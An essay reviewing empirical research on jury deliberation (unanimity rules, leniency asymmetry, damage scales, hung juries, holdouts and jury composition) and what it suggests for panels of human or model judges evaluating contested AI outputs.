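*Inside the Jury* (1983), by Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington, reports the most detailed experiment on decision rules. According to Saltzburg's *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science* (1985), they recruited people from jury pools in Massachusetts and formed 69 juries of twelve. Each jury watched a re-enactment of a real murder trial in which the defendant had stabbed a man outside a bar and claimed self-defence. A third of the juries needed all twelve votes for a verdict, a third needed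 ten, and a third needed eight.

| Votes needed | First-degree murder | Second-degree murder | Manslaughter | Not guilty | Hung | Average minutes of deliberation | Average holdouts when a jury reached a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 0 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 138 | 0 |
| 10 of 12 | 5 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 103 | 1.6 |
| 8 of 12 | 1 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 75 | 2.9 |

The most common verdict was the same under every rule, but the discussions differed. When a jury didn't have to be unanimous, members of small factions spoke less and large factions gained members faster. These juries also tended to stop deliberating once they had enough votes. Devine and colleagues report this across the research on decision rules.

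Hastie and colleagues also distinguished verdict-driven juries, which vote early and then argue as opposing camps, from evidence-driven juries, which put off voting and try to work out together what happened. About 28 per cent of the juries were verdict-driven, 35 per cent were evidence-driven and the rest mixed the two. Juries that didn't have to be unanimous were slightly more likely to begin with a vote.

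The researchers concluded that unanimity works better, partly because only juries that did not need a unanimous vote convicted anyone of first-degree murder, a verdict the researchers considered clearly excessive. Saltzburg doubted this conclusion because members of the ten-vote juries had been more inclined towards first-degree murder from the start. Hastie and colleagues replied by comparing juries that began with four to six members in favour of that verdict. None of the five juries that needed unanimity returned it, whereas four of the ten under the ten-vote rule did. That comparison is weak, because if the rule made no difference, all four convictions would still fall in the group of ten about 15 per cent of the time.

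Saltzburg's stronger objection is that nobody knew the correct verdict, since he thought a reasonable jury could have chosen any of the four. The researchers' experts favoured second-degree murder, as did the real jury, but a unanimity rule may push juries towards a middle verdict as a compromise. If so, the experiment scored unanimous juries against a reference label that unanimous juries had helped to create. An evaluator would do something similar by scoring a new panel on contested outputs against an old panel's consensus.

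Saltzburg also noted that nobody had told the juries to keep listening after reaching the required number of votes. Most of the mock jurors had apparently served before, and they may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to stop. He suggested telling jurors to return a verdict only when they believe more discussion wouldn't change it. The experiment can't show whether such an instruction would help.

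James Davis and colleagues (1975) assigned 720 students to juries of six or twelve and required either unanimity or a two-thirds majority. Juries under the two-thirds rule finished sooner and took fewer polls, but neither size nor rule changed the verdicts. Devine and colleagues point out that the verdicts hardly varied, which leaves the study open to the same criticism as Kessler's. They conclude that decision rules have real but small effects, which may appear consistently only when the evidence is neither very weak nor very strong.

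The Scottish research tested jury size and voting rule together. At the time, Scottish juries had fifteen members, convicted by a simple majority of eight, and could choose "not proven", a second kind of acquittal. In 2018 the researchers showed 64 juries a filmed rape or assault trial designed to be finely balanced. The juries had twelve or fifteen members and either two or three verdicts to choose from. Half needed a simple majority. The other half were asked to be unanimous, although according to the Scottish Government they could return a verdict with ten of twelve or thirteen of fifteen votes.

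The study found no significant difference in conviction rates between the various kinds of jury, but it had only 64 juries. The data on the 863 individual jurors were more informative. After deliberation, 32 per cent of jurors under simple majority favoured a guilty verdict, compared with 20 per cent under near-unanimity, although the shares had been almost equal beforehand. Jurors in groups of fifteen changed their minds less often than those in groups of twelve, perhaps because a larger minority has to give way before a larger jury can reach a verdict.

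The Scottish Government reports that requiring near-unanimity made deliberations much longer and made jurors slightly more likely to feel they had influenced the result. But they did not discuss a wider range of evidence or discuss the law more accurately. This weakens one argument for requiring unanimity, and it differs from Grim and colleagues' simulation, where longer discussion improved verdicts by bringing out more reasons. Some of the Scottish jurors may have changed sides just to reach a verdict. An evaluator who wants more reasons could ask every judge to write some down.

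### From first ballots to verdicts

Davis proposed describing the effect of deliberation with a social decision scheme, a table that gives the probability of each verdict for every possible first ballot. The simplest schemes are rules such as "a two-thirds majority wins, and otherwise the jury acquits". Researchers can also estimate the probabilities from experiments.

The second column below gives the chance of each first ballot for six people drawn at random from a population in which 60 per cent favour conviction. The last three columns come from six-person juries in the studies that Devine and colleagues combined.

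| First ballot (guilty–not guilty) | Chance of this ballot | Jury convicts | Jury acquits | Jury hangs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 5% | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 5–1 | 19% | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| 4–2 | 31% | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| 3–3 | 28% | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| 2–4 | 14% | 3% | 79% | 17% |
| 1–5 | 4% | 1% | 92% | 7% |
| 0–6 | 0.4% | 0% | 98% | 2% |

The overall chance of conviction is the chance of each ballot multiplied by the chance that it leads to conviction, added up across all ballots (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.19 × 0.83 + 0.31 × 0.45, and so on). This comes to 39 per cent. The same method gives a 36 per cent chance of acquittal and a 26 per cent chance of a hung jury. A vote without discussion would give a 54 per cent chance of conviction and an 18 per cent chance of acquittal.

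If 60 per cent of the population favour acquittal instead, the jury acquits 64 per cent of the time and convicts 15 per cent of the time. A population that leans towards acquittal is much more likely to get the verdict it favours than one that leans equally far towards conviction.

Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr documented this leniency asymmetry in 1988 by combining 12 studies. When two thirds of a jury initially favoured acquittal, it acquitted 94 per cent of the time, but when two thirds favoured conviction, it convicted only 67 per cent of the time. Across the studies, the conviction rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, while the acquittal rate never fell below 91 per cent.

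The near-unanimity juries in the Scottish research behaved in much the same way. The Scottish Government reports that 24 of the 25 juries that began with a majority for acquittal acquitted, while five of the six that began with a majority for conviction failed to reach a verdict.

The figures in the table are rough. They pool many cases and decision rules, and a four-to-two ballot may be more common in some kinds of case than in others. Mock juries also hang much more often than real ones, partly because researchers limit how long they can deliberate. The asymmetry may also be weaker in court, since evenly split real juries convicted at least half the time in the two surveys that Devine and colleagues cite.

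A scheme describes how votes change without explaining why. Jurors might follow the majority because it makes more arguments or because they dislike standing alone. Garold Stasser and colleagues (1984) separated these explanations by asking two members of a four-to-two majority to argue for the other side. How the other jurors changed their minds followed the number of arguments they heard for each verdict, not the number of people who had originally supported it. Tanford and Penrod (1986) found signs of both influences in juries deciding three charges. The content of the discussion mattered most for the first charge, and the size of the factions seemed to decide the later ones.

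The order of voting can also put pressure on jurors. Davis and colleagues (1988) had evenly split juries of six vote one at a time. When the three jurors who favoured conviction voted first in an early poll, the fourth juror was five times as likely to abandon an acquittal vote as jurors who voted simultaneously. Juries acquitted 75 per cent of the time when the acquittal side voted first and 61 per cent when the conviction side did. An evaluator can avoid this by having all judges vote at the same time.

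### Whether an evaluation has a default verdict

In a criminal trial, the defendant is acquitted unless the prosecution proves its case. MacCoun and Kerr tested whether this rule explains the leniency asymmetry. They gave some mock juries the usual criminal standard of proof and told others to choose whichever side had the better evidence, as in a civil case. The advantage for acquittal appeared only under the criminal standard. This makes sense because under that standard a juror who favours acquittal only has to raise a reasonable doubt, while an opponent has to remove it.

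Since 1 January 2026, the *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* has required at least ten of fifteen jurors to vote guilty for a conviction. If fewer do, the jury must return a not guilty verdict, so it can't hang. The Act also abolished the not proven verdict, which the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* calls widely misunderstood.

The mock-jury research helped inform this reform but did not test a threshold of ten votes out of fifteen, since its fifteen-person juries needed either eight votes or thirteen. The Law Society of Scotland's *New laws send criminal justice system into uncharted waters* (2025) described the changes as untested, and as of June 2026 nobody had fully assessed their practical effect, according to WS Society's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* (2026). The reforms also allow more detailed research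 into real deliberations, which may provide better evidence.

Povilonis (2026) points out that the US Supreme Court requires unanimity for a conviction but has never held that the Constitution requires it for an acquittal. Most American courts require it anyway, so a divided jury hangs instead of acquitting.

Evaluations of contested outputs often have no default answer. Anthropic's cut-off of 0.5, for example, is close to the civil standard. If judges are not told to favour one answer when in doubt, there is little reason to expect the leniency asymmetry to carry over.

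If an evaluation requires more than a simple majority, however, it needs a default result for panels that fall short, and that default can decide many of the results. Suppose fifteen judges vote on whether the reply on assisted dying is fair, and nine find it unfair. The reply passes if a finding of "unfair" needs ten votes, but fails if a finding of "fair" needs ten. With this threshold, the default settles every split from nine–six to six–nine. If the population is evenly divided, about 70 per cent of random panels will fall in that range.

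The right default depends on how the verdict will be used. A company that removes biased replies from its training data may prefer to discard too many rather than too few, so it could require ten votes to keep a reply. If it plans to accuse a competitor of political bias, it should probably require ten votes for "unfair". An evaluator who only wants to know what people think of the reply can report the vote count and needs no default.

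### Outrage, dollars and the scale given to judges

Many evaluations ask for a score instead of a yes or no. The closest evidence from jury research concerns punitive damages, sums a civil jury can add to a plaintiff's compensation to punish the defendant. Jurors have to make a moral judgement and then turn it into a number.

In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein asked 899 jury-eligible people in Texas to judge companies that had injured someone. Some rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and others how severely it should be punished, both on scales from 0 to 6. A third group set the damages in dollars. The researchers then drew random sets of twelve answers and treated the median of each set as a jury's verdict.

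They measured how closely two such juries would agree across the cases and found a correlation of 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but only 0.42 for dollar amounts. People largely agreed about which companies had behaved worst but named very different sums.

The researchers attribute the variation in awards to the dollar scale, which has no upper limit and nothing to show what a given sum means. Each juror has to make up a rate for converting outrage into dollars. If two people both rate a company 5 out of 6, one might write down $50,000 and the other $5 million. A panel of twelve cannot fully average out such differences, because its median depends heavily on whose rate falls in the middle.

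*Deliberating about Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) tested whether discussion makes awards more predictable by letting jurors settle on a shared rate. More than 3,000 people took part, in over 500 juries of six. Each person first recorded a private judgement, and the jury then had to agree on a punishment rating from 0 to 8 and on a sum of money. After deliberation, dollar awards were even less predictable and also higher, which Schkade and colleagues called a severity shift. The jury's award was usually higher than the median of its members' private awards, and in 27 per cent of juries it was at least as high as the highest private award.

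Discussion raised jurors' punishment ratings when they started high and lowered them when they started low. So a panel that discusses two chatbots may report a larger gap between them than its members saw beforehand. An evaluator who allows discussion should therefore record each judge's score first and keep it.

The authors suggested that people who want a higher dollar award have an easier case to argue. In criminal trials, people arguing for leniency have the advantage, so which side is favoured seems to depend on the task. A judge who thinks a chatbot's reply is biased can quote the offending sentence, while one who thinks it is fair has to defend the whole text. Discussion might therefore push panels towards finding bias, although these experiments did not test that.

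Kahneman and colleagues' results support giving judges a bounded scale, such as 0 to 6, with a description of each point and perhaps a sample reply to illustrate it. Open-ended questions, such as how many times worse one reply is than another, would bring back the disagreement about units that affected dollar awards. But a better scale removes only that disagreement. The participants mostly shared the same moral reaction to a company that had injured someone, but people judging a reply about assisted dying may not. If half the panel gives the reply a 1 and the other half a 5, the average of 3 describes a view that nobody holds, so the evaluator should report the full spread of scores.

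The midpoint of a rating scale needs care, as the Scottish experience with the "not proven" verdict suggests. Of the 32 mock juries that could choose it, 26 acquitted, 24 of them with a not proven verdict. Before deliberation, 28 per cent of jurors with the third option favoured a guilty verdict, compared with 38 per cent of those without it. Jurors had inconsistent ideas of what "not proven" meant. Some chose it because the prosecution had not proved its case, others because they could not decide between two accounts. A judge who gives a reply 3 out of 6 could likewise mean that it is moderately biased, or that they can't tell. Adding a "can't tell" option would let the evaluator count those answers separately.

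## How real juries treat holdouts and reach agreement

Courts almost never let researchers watch a real jury deliberate, so most evidence about what happens in the jury room comes from jurors' own accounts. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel collected the best-known set for *The American Jury* (1966) by interviewing jurors from 225 criminal trials in two urban courts. They used the interviews to reconstruct each jury's first ballot, then compared it with the verdict. In about nine out of ten cases, the side with a majority on the first ballot won.

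Kalven and Zeisel concluded that deliberation does little to decide a case. They compared it to developing a photograph, because the picture is already on the film. *The Hung Jury* (Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues) calls this conclusion controversial, although newer figures look similar. *Are Hung Juries A Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002) studied four American courts in 2000 and 2001. It found that 89 per cent of juries leaning towards conviction on the first ballot still leaned that way on the last. For juries leaning towards acquittal, the figure was 87 per cent.

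But juries often talk at length before they vote, as Diamond, Rose and Murphy (2005) point out in *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement*, so comparing first ballots with verdicts misses any earlier persuasion. Jurors may also misremember the vote. If they know that the jury convicted, they could easily recall the first ballot as more lopsided than it was. In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans (2009) reanalysed the data from the four courts and found that members of the same jury sometimes gave different numbers for the same vote.

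The first majority may also win less often when a jury has more than two options. Hastie and colleagues gave their mock juries four possible verdicts, and 13 of the 69 juries did not reach the first majority's choice, including four that hung.

Even if the figure of nine in ten is right, it only describes verdicts. When a jury goes from eight votes for conviction to twelve, the first majority has won, but a third of the jurors have changed their votes, and the count doesn't show why.

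### Persuasion and compliance

Suppose ten of twelve judges think the reply on assisted dying is fair and two do not. One of the two had overlooked a sentence about safeguards, and changes her mind when somebody points it out. The other still thinks the reply is unfair, but he is tired of arguing and votes with the rest. The final count of twelve to nothing doesn't distinguish his compliance from her change of mind. In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard called the process that changed her vote informational influence and the one that changed his normative influence.

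Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s showed how strong the pressure to comply can be. Participants had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth, a task people working alone almost never got wrong. Asch had secretly told everyone else in the room to give the same wrong answer, and participants went along with it about a third of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, participants went along with the group only about a quarter as often.

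An ally gives a dissenter some evidence that the disagreement is reasonable, and shares the awkwardness of it. Allies mattered in Roper's mock juries, and Kalven and Zeisel inferred that they matter in real ones too. Some juries hung with only one or two holdouts left, but those holdouts seemed to need allies at the start to last that long.

Unlike Asch's participants, who could see which line was correct, a judge deciding whether a reply is fair has nothing comparable to check. She may therefore find it hard to tell whether she has changed her mind or just given in.

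### Why juries hang

Hannaford-Agor and colleagues studied hung juries for the National Center for State Courts, an American research organisation, after prosecutors complained that unreasonable holdouts were blocking convictions. They first collected court statistics from 30 large urban counties, where an average of 6.2 per cent of jury trials for serious crimes ended in a hung jury. Rates ranged from 0.1 per cent in Pierce County, Washington, to 14.8 per cent in Los Angeles. The rates varied partly because some courts counted a jury as hung if it failed to agree on at least one charge, and others only if it agreed on none.

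The researchers then surveyed the judge, lawyers and jurors in trials in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington, DC, and Maricopa County, Arizona. They collected usable data on 382 trials, including answers from 3,497 jurors. In these courts, 7.5 per cent of juries hung on every charge and 12.8 per cent on at least one. These rates don't represent the country, because the researchers chose Los Angeles and Washington partly for their reputation for hung juries, and many other courts refused to take part.

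A single stubborn juror seldom caused a jury to hang. Of 43 hung juries whose final vote was known, 18 (42 per cent) ended with one or two people in the minority, the same share Kalven and Zeisel had found. About half of those 18, or roughly a fifth of all 43, had a lone holdout.

First-ballot results support the same conclusion. The table below shows how often juries hung on at least one charge after different first ballots, calculated from Hannaford-Agor and colleagues' counts.

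| First ballot, for a jury of twelve | Juries | Hung | Share that hung |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least ten on one side | 174 | 5 | 3% |
| Eight or nine on one side | 99 | 16 | 16% |
| Six or seven on one side | 54 | 8 | 15% |

A jury that started with three or four dissenters was about as likely to hang as one that started evenly divided. Juries that started with two or fewer dissenters rarely hung.

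The jurors' ratings suggest that unclear evidence leads to deadlock. None of the juries that found the evidence clearest hung, compared with 24 per cent of those that found it most ambiguous. However, jurors gave these ratings after the trial, and people who have just failed to agree have a reason to call the evidence ambiguous. The judges' and lawyers' ratings of ambiguity did not differ significantly between hung juries and the rest. The judges also forecast the chance of deadlock before they knew the outcome, which is better evidence. On average they gave a 38 per cent chance to juries that later hung and 19 per cent to juries that reached a verdict, so some sign of deadlock was already visible in the case or the jury.

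Jurors on hung juries were also more likely to think that the legally correct outcome was unfair. They reported more conflict, more domination by one or two people and more unreasonable fellow jurors. Some of those complaints just describe what a deadlock feels like, and the researchers accept that poor relations within a jury may not explain why it hung.

To separate the causes, the researchers read through the file of each of the 46 juries that hung on any charge and identified a main reason in 43:

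| Reason | Main cause | Contributing cause |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | 27 | 3 |
| Doubts about police testimony | 7 | 5 |
| Doubts about the fairness of the law or its result | 7 | 5 |
| Complicated case | 2 | 12 |
| Poor discussion | 0 | 13 |

They call this exercise exploratory, and no second person coded the files independently. Still, the results make it hard to argue that a reasonable majority facing one unreasonable holdout is the usual case.

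In one drug trial, eleven jurors voted to convict and the twelfth, who thought the law itself was unfair, voted to acquit. A human rater may similarly understand the instructions for judging "fairness" but reject them, for instance because she thinks a chatbot should not give both sides of a question about ending people's lives. Discussing the reply further would not resolve that disagreement, and the evaluator needs to know that it is about the instructions.

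Judges sometimes pressure juries that report a deadlock. The best-known method is the Allen charge, named after an 1896 Supreme Court case. It asks jurors in the minority to reconsider because most of their colleagues disagree with them. Twenty juries in the study received a version of it. Ten reached a verdict on every count and ten hung on at least one. Of the 16 deadlocked juries that received no help, eight agreed and eight hung. These results give no sign that the Allen charge worked, though the numbers are small and judges decided which juries received it.

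In the nine counties with data on what happened after a jury hung, 32 per cent of cases ended in a guilty plea, 22 per cent were dismissed and 32 per cent went to a new jury. Of those new juries, 69 per cent convicted, 19 per cent acquitted and only 8 per cent hung again. The first deadlocks probably depended partly on who happened to sit on the jury, because far more of the second juries should have hung if only the case mattered. However, prosecutors may have retried the stronger cases or presented them better the second time.

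### Jurors who would have decided otherwise

Most dissenters do not hang a jury. The questionnaire asked each juror what the verdict would have been "if it were entirely up to you as a one-person jury". Waters and Hans compared the answers with the juries' outcomes in 367 of the trials to find dissenters who went along with the majority.

The article's abstract mistakenly states that over a third of jurors would privately have voted against their jury's decision. The figure behind this claim, 38 per cent, is the share of *juries* with at least one such juror. That share of juries rises to 46 per cent when the comparison uses the jury's decision on the first charge, and to 54 per cent when it uses the final vote. In the article's table, 351 of 3,497 jurors, or 10 per cent, were dissenters. Leaving out the roughly 420 people who skipped the question would raise this to about 11 per cent.

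Dissenters also clustered in certain juries. If each juror had independently had a 10 per cent chance of disagreeing, about 60 per cent of juries would have had at least one dissenter among the roughly nine members who answered. Only 38 per cent did, which suggests that disagreement depended more on the case, or on what happened in the jury room, than on some jurors being contrary by nature.

Of the 351 dissenters, 269 went along with the verdict and 82 held out until the jury hung. Those who wanted an acquittal held out much more often:

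| Private preference | Dissenters | Held out | Share that held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquit | 167 | 59 | 35% |
| Convict | 184 | 23 | 12.5% |

This resembles the leniency asymmetry in mock juries, but the comparison of first and final ballots in the same trials showed no such asymmetry.

The 269 did not necessarily all comply against their judgement. Some may have taken the question to be about their view before the discussion. Others may have personally disliked the result but thought the law required it, and so deferred to the law rather than to the other jurors. The jurors who went along had been less certain on the first ballot than the holdouts and found the case harder to decide. More than 40 per cent of them said they had changed their minds during deliberation, compared with about a quarter of other jurors, so many were probably partly persuaded. Those who went along were also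 less satisfied with the verdict than the majority and slightly less likely to say they had enough time to express their views, as one would expect if some had simply given in.

Secret ballots may help dissenters hold out. They were more common on juries with dissenters. Fifty-three per cent of holdouts reported one, compared with 47 per cent of dissenters who went along with the majority and 37 per cent of jurors in the majority. Waters and Hans also found that dissenters who favoured acquittal were more likely to hold out if their jury used a secret ballot, even after allowing for how certain they were and how they viewed the evidence. However, divided juries may also be more likely to choose a secret ballot.

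### What majorities do when they have enough votes

Between 1998 and 2001, the Arizona Supreme Court allowed researchers to film civil juries as part of a test of another reform. Diamond, Rose and Murphy used 50 of these recordings to study what happens when a jury of eight needs only six votes for a verdict. They could hear what jurors said instead of relying on memory. The sample came from one county, and only 22 per cent of eligible trials took part, mainly because lawyers or their clients refused. More than half the cases concerned car accidents.

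When the Supreme Court approved split verdicts in *Johnson v. Louisiana* (1972), the companion case to *Apodaca*, the majority predicted that jurors would outvote a minority only after reasoned argument no longer had any effect. The dissenting justices expected jurors to stop listening to holdouts once they had enough votes for a verdict. The recordings contain examples of both behaviors.

Thirty-three of the 50 juries agreed on every claim, one hung, and 16 decided at least one claim with one or two jurors dissenting. In 37 juries, someone mentioned before the verdict that they did not all have to agree. Someone said so in the first ten minutes in six of the 16 split juries and six of the 33 unanimous ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

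Some majorities used the rule to end an argument. In one case, seven jurors blamed both drivers for an accident and the eighth blamed only the plaintiff. The foreperson asked the bailiff whether the eighth juror had to stay. After learning that he did, the foreperson told him, "All right, no offense, but we are going to ignore you." The eighth juror said little after that, although another juror later conceded that his argument had some merit.

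In another case, one juror explained why she wanted to give an injured man a modest award while the others were signing the verdict against him. Two of them began to agree with her, but a third replied that they were already signing, and the discussion ended. The trial judge would also have awarded the man damages.

Other juries kept trying to persuade people whose votes they didn't need. One group of seven argued at length with a woman who wanted a larger award, and applauded when she gave in. She said another juror had convinced her by pointing out that insurance had already paid the plaintiff's medical bills. This jury reached unanimity by persuading her, but the argument relied on information that jurors were legally required to disregard.

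One Arizona foreperson disagreed with her jury's verdict but signed for the whole group anyway, saying that her vote made no difference. In Arizona, only the foreperson signs a unanimous verdict, while every juror who agrees must sign a split one, so her signature recorded a split verdict as unanimous.

Diamond and colleagues looked for signs that the outvoted jurors were eccentric and found none. These holdouts spoke as much as other jurors and favoured plaintiffs about as often as defendants. None of the holdouts in the 16 cases justified their position by misremembering evidence or misunderstanding the law. Nearly all the disputes were about which witness to believe. The exception was a dispute over the meaning of a confusing instruction, which the lone holdout had read correctly and the majority had misread. The discussion stopped when the majority saw that it had enough votes.

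The researchers who assessed the arguments favour unanimity, but the trial judges provided a separate check by recording their own verdicts while the juries deliberated. In the 14 split cases that allowed a comparison, the judge agreed with the majority eight times and at least partly with the holdouts six times. When the jury was unanimous, the judge agreed with it in about 80 per cent of cases. This shows that an experienced professional could hold the holdouts' positions, though not that those positions were right, since judges can be wrong too.

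Jurors also rated their deliberations on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Average rating | Outvoted jurors | Majority on split juries | Unanimous juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own influence | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Open-mindedness of the others | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| How thoroughly the jury considered everyone's views | 4.9 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

Even the winners on split juries thought their discussions less thorough than members of unanimous juries did, so losing the vote can't be the only reason for low ratings. Perhaps people remember a discussion more fondly when it ends in agreement. But Hastie and colleagues found the same difference when they randomly assigned voting rules to mock juries, which makes it more likely that the rule itself contributes.

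### Herding and stubbornness

In *Inferring models of opinion dynamics from aggregated jury data*, Burghardt, Rand and Girvan (2019) built several mathematical models of how jurors might change their minds. They had records of how juries finally voted and how long they deliberated, but not of what anyone said, and they checked which model best reproduced the combined pattern of votes and times. In the best-fitting model, jurors influence one another (herding) and become more likely to stick to their opinions as time passes (stubbornness). This combination can explain why hung juries take so much longer than others.

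If the model is right, most changes of position happen early, keeping a deadlocked panel talking brings diminishing returns, and the first opinions judges hear matter a great deal. The evidence is indirect, however, since a different process might produce a similar pattern of votes and times. The model also can't distinguish persuasion from compliance, because both turn a minority vote into a majority one.

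### For and against requiring agreement

The argument for requiring unanimity is that a majority must address an objection if it needs the objector's vote. The two Arizona juries, which didn't need unanimity, stopped listening once they had enough votes for a verdict. A jury that needed every vote would at least have had a reason to ask the judge what the confusing instruction meant.

Deadlock is a modest problem in civil trials, though critics of unanimity worry about it and about delay. Juries hung in 0.8 per cent of federal civil trials from 1980 to 1997, and in 2.7 per cent of civil trials in Delaware, where all twelve jurors had to agree. Diamond and colleagues estimate that allowing split verdicts would avoid a second trial in about one in 200 civil cases. For criminal trials, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues calculate that accepting verdicts of eleven to one or ten to two would remove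 about 42 per cent of hung juries, if the rule change did not affect the discussion.

In *Johnson*, Justice Powell argued from Kalven and Zeisel's figures that allowing non-unanimous verdicts made little difference. Juries hung in 5.6 per cent of trials in states that required unanimity and 3.1 per cent in states that did not. But the second figure comes from only two hung juries in 64 trials in Oregon and Louisiana, which is hardly enough to support a conclusion in either direction.

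False consensus is a more serious objection for an evaluator. In Arizona, 32 per cent of the filmed juries ended divided, and court records show that about 34 per cent of civil verdicts in Ohio and about 57 per cent in Kentucky were not unanimous. Where the law requires unanimity, only one to three per cent of civil juries hang. The courts and cases differ, but requiring unanimity very probably turns many divided juries into unanimous ones. Diamond and colleagues treat this as a sign that holdouts and majorities can resolve their differences when they have to. Waters and Hans's results suggest that in a fair number of cases, some jurors stop objecting without being convinced.

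A rule that makes jurors listen before convicting someone may still be worthwhile for a court, even if the last two votes are grudging. A panel judging a contested AI output gains less from such a rule. If its members disagree about values, a grudging vote hides the disagreement the panel was meant to measure.

An evaluator can also get much of the benefit without requiring agreement. It could make the majority, whatever its size, answer each dissenter's main objection in writing before the panel's result becomes final. This would have helped the Arizona juror who had read the instruction correctly. No study described here has tested such a rule, and some majorities would no doubt write perfunctory answers.

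### Recording the votes that agreement hides

Jury researchers have had to reconstruct first ballots from jurors' memories and guess at private opinions from one ambiguous question. Someone running an evaluation can record both. They should keep each judge's private first vote and, if they allow discussion, have the judges vote privately again at the end, in addition to any vote in front of the group.

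Suppose seven of twelve judges first call the reply on assisted dying fair. After discussion, all twelve call it fair in front of the group, but only nine do so in private. At least two judges changed their minds, and three went along with a verdict they don't accept. A report that gave only the final public vote would show unanimous approval. Recording the initial, public and private judgments is also useful for a panel of language models, which can also move towards a majority when they see one another's answers.

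The private question should be worded more carefully than the one in the hung-jury study. It should ask for the judge's current opinion under the instructions as written, and a separate question should ask whether the judge agrees with those instructions. This would distinguish a judge who objects to the reply from one who objects to the standard.

Recording a first vote could make judges more stubborn. In the four courts, hung juries tended to vote earlier than juries that reached a verdict, and Hannaford-Agor and colleagues suggest that declaring a position in public hardens it. A private vote should reduce this risk, because nobody has to back down in front of others. An evaluator could test for the effect by having half the panels discuss without voting first, then comparing their final private votes with those of the other panels.

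The panel should also be free to end in deadlock. Kalven and Zeisel found that juries hung in 10 per cent of the cases judges considered close, but in only 2 per cent of those that were clear and easy to follow. A deadlock is therefore some evidence that the question is hard. Pressing the minority to reconsider, as a judge does with an Allen charge, could hide that evidence.

A panel can still hang because of an unlucky draw of judges or a badly written instruction. The retrials suggest a simple test: give the same reply to a second panel that knows nothing about the first. If the second panel splits the same way and for the same reasons, the disagreement probably exists in the population the judges were drawn from. If it agrees easily, the evaluator should look at who sat on the first panel and what they said to each other before deciding which result to believe.

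## Whether the make-up of a jury changes its verdicts

A second panel can show that a result depended on who was judging, but not which differences between the judges mattered. Comparing all-white and mixed juries in court records is difficult because mixed juries sit mostly in places with mixed populations, where the crimes, police and prosecutors may also be different. Lawyers also choose jurors with the case in mind. If prosecutors try hardest to remove Black jurors when their evidence is weak, all-white juries will hear weaker cases, so they may convict no more often than mixed juries even if they are harsher.

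Several studies of real trials found that juries with more white members were harsher towards non-white defendants. Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, points out that these findings are only correlations.

Researchers can get round this problem by comparing trials by the make-up of the jury pool rather than the final jury, which the lawyers helped to choose. A court calls a new pool of people at random for each day's trials. In a county with few Black residents, whether a pool includes a Black person is largely luck and has nothing to do with the evidence in the case.

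### What random jury pools show

Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson used this method in 2012 to study more than 700 felony trials held in Sarasota and Lake counties in Florida between 2000 and 2010. The average jury pool had 27 people. About 40 per cent of the pools had no Black member, and most of the others had one or two.

| Jury pool | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted |
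|---|---|---|
| No Black member | 81% | 66% |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% |

The gap under all-white pools is 16 points after the researchers adjust for differences between the cases. Stronger evidence against Black defendants could produce such a gap, but it can't explain why the gap disappeared when the pool had a Black member. Defendants faced all-white pools by chance, so the evidence should have been about equally strong in both rows of the table.

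With equal numbers of Black and white defendants, the overall conviction rate would have been almost the same under all-white pools (73.5 per cent) as under mixed ones (72 per cent). Differences can cancel out and leave totals similar, as with the graders in Anthropic's test.

It is harder to explain how one or two people in a pool could have such a large effect. If the lawyers had picked Florida's six jurors at random from the 27 people, a lone Black member of the pool would have been seated 22 per cent of the time, and at least one of two Black members 40 per cent of the time. If only seated jurors mattered, their presence would have had to change the gap by 40 percentage points or more. Perhaps Black members of the pool influenced the other jurors before the trial began, or lawyers used challenges on them that they would otherwise have used on someone else. The true effect may also be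 smaller than the estimate, which is imprecise because it relies on only 700 trials divided into four groups.

The same researchers later studied Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, in *Unequal Jury Representation and Its Consequences* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2022). They found that people from mostly white and high-income neighbourhoods were substantially overrepresented on juries. When more of these people turned up by chance, juries convicted Black defendants more often and gave them longer sentences. The researchers estimate that equal representation would halve Black defendants' median sentence and cut their chance of a life sentence by 67 per cent. They extrapolated from day-to-day variation to a permanent change in who serves, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

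Mark Hoekstra and Brittany Street used a similar method to study jurors' sex, relying on the random order in which two large Florida counties listed potential jurors. When the expected share of jurors of the defendant's own sex rose by about 10 percentage points, the conviction rate on drug charges fell by 18 points. They found no effect on other charges. The drug result remained significant after they corrected for testing several kinds of charge, which makes a chance finding more likely.

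### Lay judges from political parties

Race and sex are at best rough signs of what a juror values. Swedish courts allow a more direct test because political parties nominate the lay judges. In serious criminal cases, three lay judges sit with one professional judge. Each of the four has one vote, and the court records any dissent.

*Politics in the Courtroom* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2019) covers 956 cases tried in Gothenburg from 2009 to 2012, most of them involving violence, threats or sexual offences. Court staff set the lay judges' dates long in advance, and lay judges learned which case they would hear only when they arrived. Staff tried to give murder and rape cases to groups with some experience, but leaving out the most serious cases did not change the main results.

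A lay judge from the Sweden Democrats, a far-right party that opposes immigration, raised the chance of conviction by 17 percentage points when the defendant had an Arabic name. A lay judge from the Left Party, which campaigns as a feminist party, raised it by 14 points when there was a female victim. Yet in a national survey that Anwar and colleagues analysed, Left Party supporters were 15 points less likely than Social Democrats to favour longer prison sentences, so a lay judge's general harshness can't explain both results. The effect seems to have depended on whether the case touched on an issue the party campaigned on.

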